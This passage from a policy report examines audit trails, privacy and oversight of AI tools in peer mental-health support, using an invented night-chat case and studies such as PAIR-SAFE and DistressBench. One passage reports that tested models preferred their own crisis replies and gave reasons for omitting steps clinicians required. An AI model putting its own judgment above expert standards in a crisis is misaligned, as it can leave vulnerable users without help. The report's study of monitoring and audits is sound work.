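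For example, *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions to a model but can see only the ones it wrote. Suppose the platform tells the summariser to write two sentences, and the charity tells it to concentrate on practical problems. Both instructions are reasonable, but together they leave little room for a goodbye to a sister. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same kind of risk, which arises from how the parts interact and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. It adds that companies probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons.

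Cobbe and colleagues argue from how the industry and the law work, not from measurements of how much particular companies can see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers still have relatively little evidence about which organisations depend on which. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies, which would help with the summariser but not with Joan's silence, because there was no message to trace.

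### What a useful record holds

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a time-stamped record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It would combine technical facts, such as which model version was running, with decisions, such as who approved it and on what conditions.

One of their invented cases resembles the night chat. A health system gives its doctors an assistant that drafts notes after each visit. Months later, safety staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the staff need to know which version and instructions it was using, and how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any changes. Ojewale and colleagues think that in many organisations these details are scattered across suppliers' documents,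 settings pages and emails.

For the night chat, a useful record would contain the following:

| What to record | Who could record it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version and all its instructions | The model company, the platform and the charity, each for its own part | Whether a recent change made omissions more likely |
| The exact text the model received | The platform | Whether the line about the sister reached the model |
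| The summary and the draft reply | The platform | Whether the model left the line out |
| What Daniel opened, edited and sent, with times | The platform | Whether he saw the original messages, and which words were his |
| Every alert, and the rule that triggers one | The platform | Why the moderator's screen stayed blank |
| Who received each alert or hand-off, when, and what they replied | The charity and the platform | Whether anyone had agreed to call for help |

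The entries need a shared reference number, or nobody can match the platform's records with the charity's. For each alert or hand-off, the record should show that a named person accepted the task, not just that the message was sent.

Even a complete log doesn't identify the alerts that should have happened but didn't, so somebody has to read a sample of the chats that triggered none. The log will also miss a volunteer who asks ChatGPT for advice in another window. It won't show why Joan made her assumption either, so someone would have to ask her, preferably within a day or two. Four friends running an informal forum can't keep a log like this, but they could still write down who has agreed to ring for help.

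### Confidentiality and the fear of being watched

Such a log would hold some of the most private things people write. Someone who chose an anonymous service may not want three organisations to keep a minute-by-minute record of their crisis. Fear of the police made many of Trans Lifeline's callers guarded, and transcripts could make users guarded too. Crisis Text Line's past data-sharing with Loris.ai gives users some reason to worry.

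Records can also change how helpers behave. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. But 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Only 18 were concerned that the data might be reused.

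The respondents came from many industries through an online recruitment site, so the proportions may be quite different among volunteers. Still, a volunteer might open the original messages without reading them, because the log records only the click. Another might avoid saying anything personal, knowing that a supervisor could read it later. That would damage peer support in much the way Shery Mead feared liability would.

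The charity could reduce these problems by storing the record of events separately from the text. One log would hold times, model versions, alerts and hand-offs, but no messages, and the charity might keep it for two years. The messages, summaries and drafts would go into a locked store that deletes them after, say, 90 days unless somebody reports an injury or makes a complaint. The log alone would show that Daniel never opened the messages and that Joan raised no alarm. An investigator would need the text to find out whether the model left out the line about the sister.

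Early deletion is a problem because injured people and their families may take a long time to ask questions. Months after Sophie Rottenberg died, a friend found her conversations with ChatGPT. No retention period suits both the user who wants to be forgotten and the family that wants an explanation. The service should at least tell people what it keeps before they start writing, and let them ask for a copy or earlier deletion. If it doesn't know who its users are, it may never learn that one of them came to harm.

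### Four places to put the audit

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people who worked in or around AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. They divided auditors into a company's in-house staff, contractors it hires, and outsiders who have no contract with it. Of the contractors, 58 per cent lacked the data or technical access they needed, as did 50 per cent of the outsiders and none of the in-house auditors. But in-house auditors seldom publish what they find. Across the three groups, 80 per cent of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made.

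These percentages are rough because only 12 in-house auditors, 16 contractors and 11 outsiders answered, most respondents were American or European, and all answered before ChatGPT existed. But the conflict between access and independence seems likely to persist, and it affects all four options for who audits a support network.

The cheapest arrangement is for each party to audit itself. The platform would test its alerts, the charity would review its volunteers, and the model company would test the model. Each knows its own system and can correct it quickly. But nobody would add up the 352 lost warnings, and some parties might avoid looking for problems. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that companies avoided audits because knowing about a problem might expose them to lawsuits or oblige them to fix it.

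A service organisation is better placed to trace a warning through the whole network, because it designed the hand-offs and can demand the platform's records if its contract allows. But it would be judging its own decision to give one moderator forty chats. It may also lack the means to evaluate the quality of its work, which Peng and colleagues describe as a common problem in peer-run organisations.

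Small numbers make the charity's task harder. If it handles 3,000 chats a month and one in 100 contains a danger sign, it will receive about 30 signs and, at the invented rates, lose ten or eleven. A random sample of 200 chats would contain about two signs, and on average fewer than one that got lost, so even careful monthly checks could find very little.

The model company has more money and technical skill than anyone else in the network. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test of AI responses that it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, which no small charity could afford. OpenAI has made the test available, so charities and platforms can benefit from it too. But a model company sees at most what enters and leaves its model. To learn whether the moderator called an ambulance, it would need the charity to hand over still more private information.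 It also has an interest in finding that the volunteer was at fault. Partnership on AI works closely with these companies and held its workshop on the subject at OpenAI's office, yet its *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that companies' internal checks can't substitute for independent oversight.

An independent body, such as a regulator, an accreditor or a university team, could find faults too rare for one charity to notice, as could the company that makes the AI model. If a team cost $600,000 a year and 300 charities split the cost equally, each would pay $2,000 a year.

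The difficulties are access and payment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that auditors' independence suffers when the organisations they examine select, pay or employ them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. It hired an outside auditor, then faced criticism for misrepresenting the results and for requiring readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

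Transluce, a research organisation, negotiated better terms for a study it published in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access so it could compare their consumer apps with the versions developers use. It published its data, a template of the legal agreements and an account of how its working conditions might have affected its independence. Outsiders can evidently get good access when companies agree, but unless a law requires it, they have to ask each time.

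| Who audits | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party for itself | Full for its own part, poor across hand-offs | Varies | Low | Low for each, with much duplication |
| Service organisation | Good for volunteers and hand-offs; needs contracts for the rest | Good on peer support, often poor on models | Low on its own decisions, higher on its suppliers' | Heavy for a small charity |
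| Model company | Good for a model it hosts, poor for what people do next | High on models, limited on peer support | Low | Affordable, and one test serves many customers |
| Independent body | Depends on law or contract | Can hire people with both kinds | High if those it audits don't choose or pay it | High in total, modest if many services share it |

### Checking replies before they go out

A later audit can't help someone during a conversation. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to check AI-written support as the conversation happens. One model writes a reply, and a second model, the Judge, compares it with a standard used to assess motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. The Judge then approves the reply or returns it with comments for the first model to revise.

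Kim and colleagues simulated 259 conversations with each of three arrangements: no Judge, a Judge with general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy, and a Judge with the counselling standard. The general Judge sent back 0.39 per cent of replies, compared with almost 33 per cent for the Judge with the standard. A charity that simply tells a model to look out for unsafe replies may therefore get a checker that approves nearly every reply.

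A clinician on the research team compared 48 replies before and after revision, and thought 30 had clearly improved, 8 were about the same and 10 were worse. Some of the worse ones had lost an open question and gained a supportive statement. Sixty mental health professionals also rated revised replies higher than the originals on six of seven scales. The study's main scores are less convincing because they came from the Judge itself.

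The Judge checks only the four most recent turns, so it could miss an earlier goodbye. It also checks the wording of replies, whereas the worst failure in the night chat was that nobody spoke to the moderator. A much simpler software check would deal with that by blocking the transfer of a chat until both volunteers have confirmed whether anyone has raised an alarm.

### Checks that already exist

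Several official and professional bodies already check parts of a support network. Helpline accreditors, for example, can act before anyone is hurt. In Britain, the Helplines Partnership, a membership body, runs a quality standard for helplines. In the United States, centres in the 988 network need accreditation, certification or a licence from an approved outside body. Accreditors typically review policies, training and supervision, so they could ask how a charity passes a chat from one shift to the next. They generally have no power to inspect a supplier's model, and many peer-run groups never apply for accreditation.

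Coroners in England and Wales can call witnesses and require documents, so an inquest may come closer than anything else to an audit of the whole network. If an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must send a report to those with the power to reduce it, who have 56 days to reply. The reports and replies are usually public. In 2022 a coroner sent such a report to the government and several social media companies after the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of material about self-harm and suicide online.

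A coroner's inquest is slow and limited. Molly Russell's finished almost five years after she died. The recipients of a coroner's report have to answer it but don't have to change anything, and the coroner isn't allowed to decide who is liable. The woman in the night chat survived, so no coroner would look at her case.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Operators must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports may not identify users, which protects privacy, but a count of referrals doesn't show how many people needed one or whether any of them reached a person. The count could also be high because a company gave a hotline number to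 everyone who sounded sad.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. Most peer-support tools probably fall outside the high-risk category. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which might cover the model behind the summariser. But the developer could report an injury only if the charity told the platform and the platform told the developer.

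### The October 2026 referral tests

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) examined the point where a chatbot should direct someone to other help, using 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm to test 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, and clinicians decided what a good answer should contain in each case. A panel of three language models scored the answers, after the researchers had checked the panel's judgements against clinicians' on a sample of 75 conversations.

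The models recognised distress much better than they acted on it. The researchers found that in 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the user with help. The best model missed a step in 15.9 per cent of the crises it recognised, and the worst in 69.6 per cent.

The headline of Nix's (2026) *Time* article on the research, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, makes the results sound worse than they were. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations with a missed step. In 94.5 per cent of them, the chatbot still offered some route to human help, though the advice was often generic or incomplete. In 8 per cent, it offered no route adequate to the danger, which implies a rate of roughly 3 per cent across all recognised crises.

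The clinicians' standard is also debatable. When the researchers showed models a reply that included a missing step, the models often preferred their own reply and gave reasons for leaving the step out. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the clinicians or the models are right. Given her own call to a hotline, Mead might occasionally favor leaving the step out too.

Transluce's study found a more favourable trend. In more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, the newer models connected users with human support considerably more often. The two studies are compatible, since models can improve a lot and still leave out steps that a clinician would include.

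None of these tests covers the human side of the hand-off. Rein and colleagues stop scoring once the model replies, so a reply with the right phone number passes even if nobody would answer the phone. Transluce also used simulated users and judged what the model wrote, as did Kim and colleagues. Sim and colleagues included human supporters in their Singapore study, but those supporters had no colleague or moderator to pass a warning to.

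A charity could test the whole chain with drills. Actors would hold 100 scripted conversations containing a danger sign, and volunteers would know that drills take place but not when. The contacts would have agreed to take part. The charity would count how many warnings reached someone who responded, and note where the others stopped. If the true success rate were 65 per cent, the result would usually be within about nine percentage points of it. The charity would need extra volunteers on those nights so that the drills didn't delay help for people in real distress, and someone would have to end each drill before a moderator called an ambulance.
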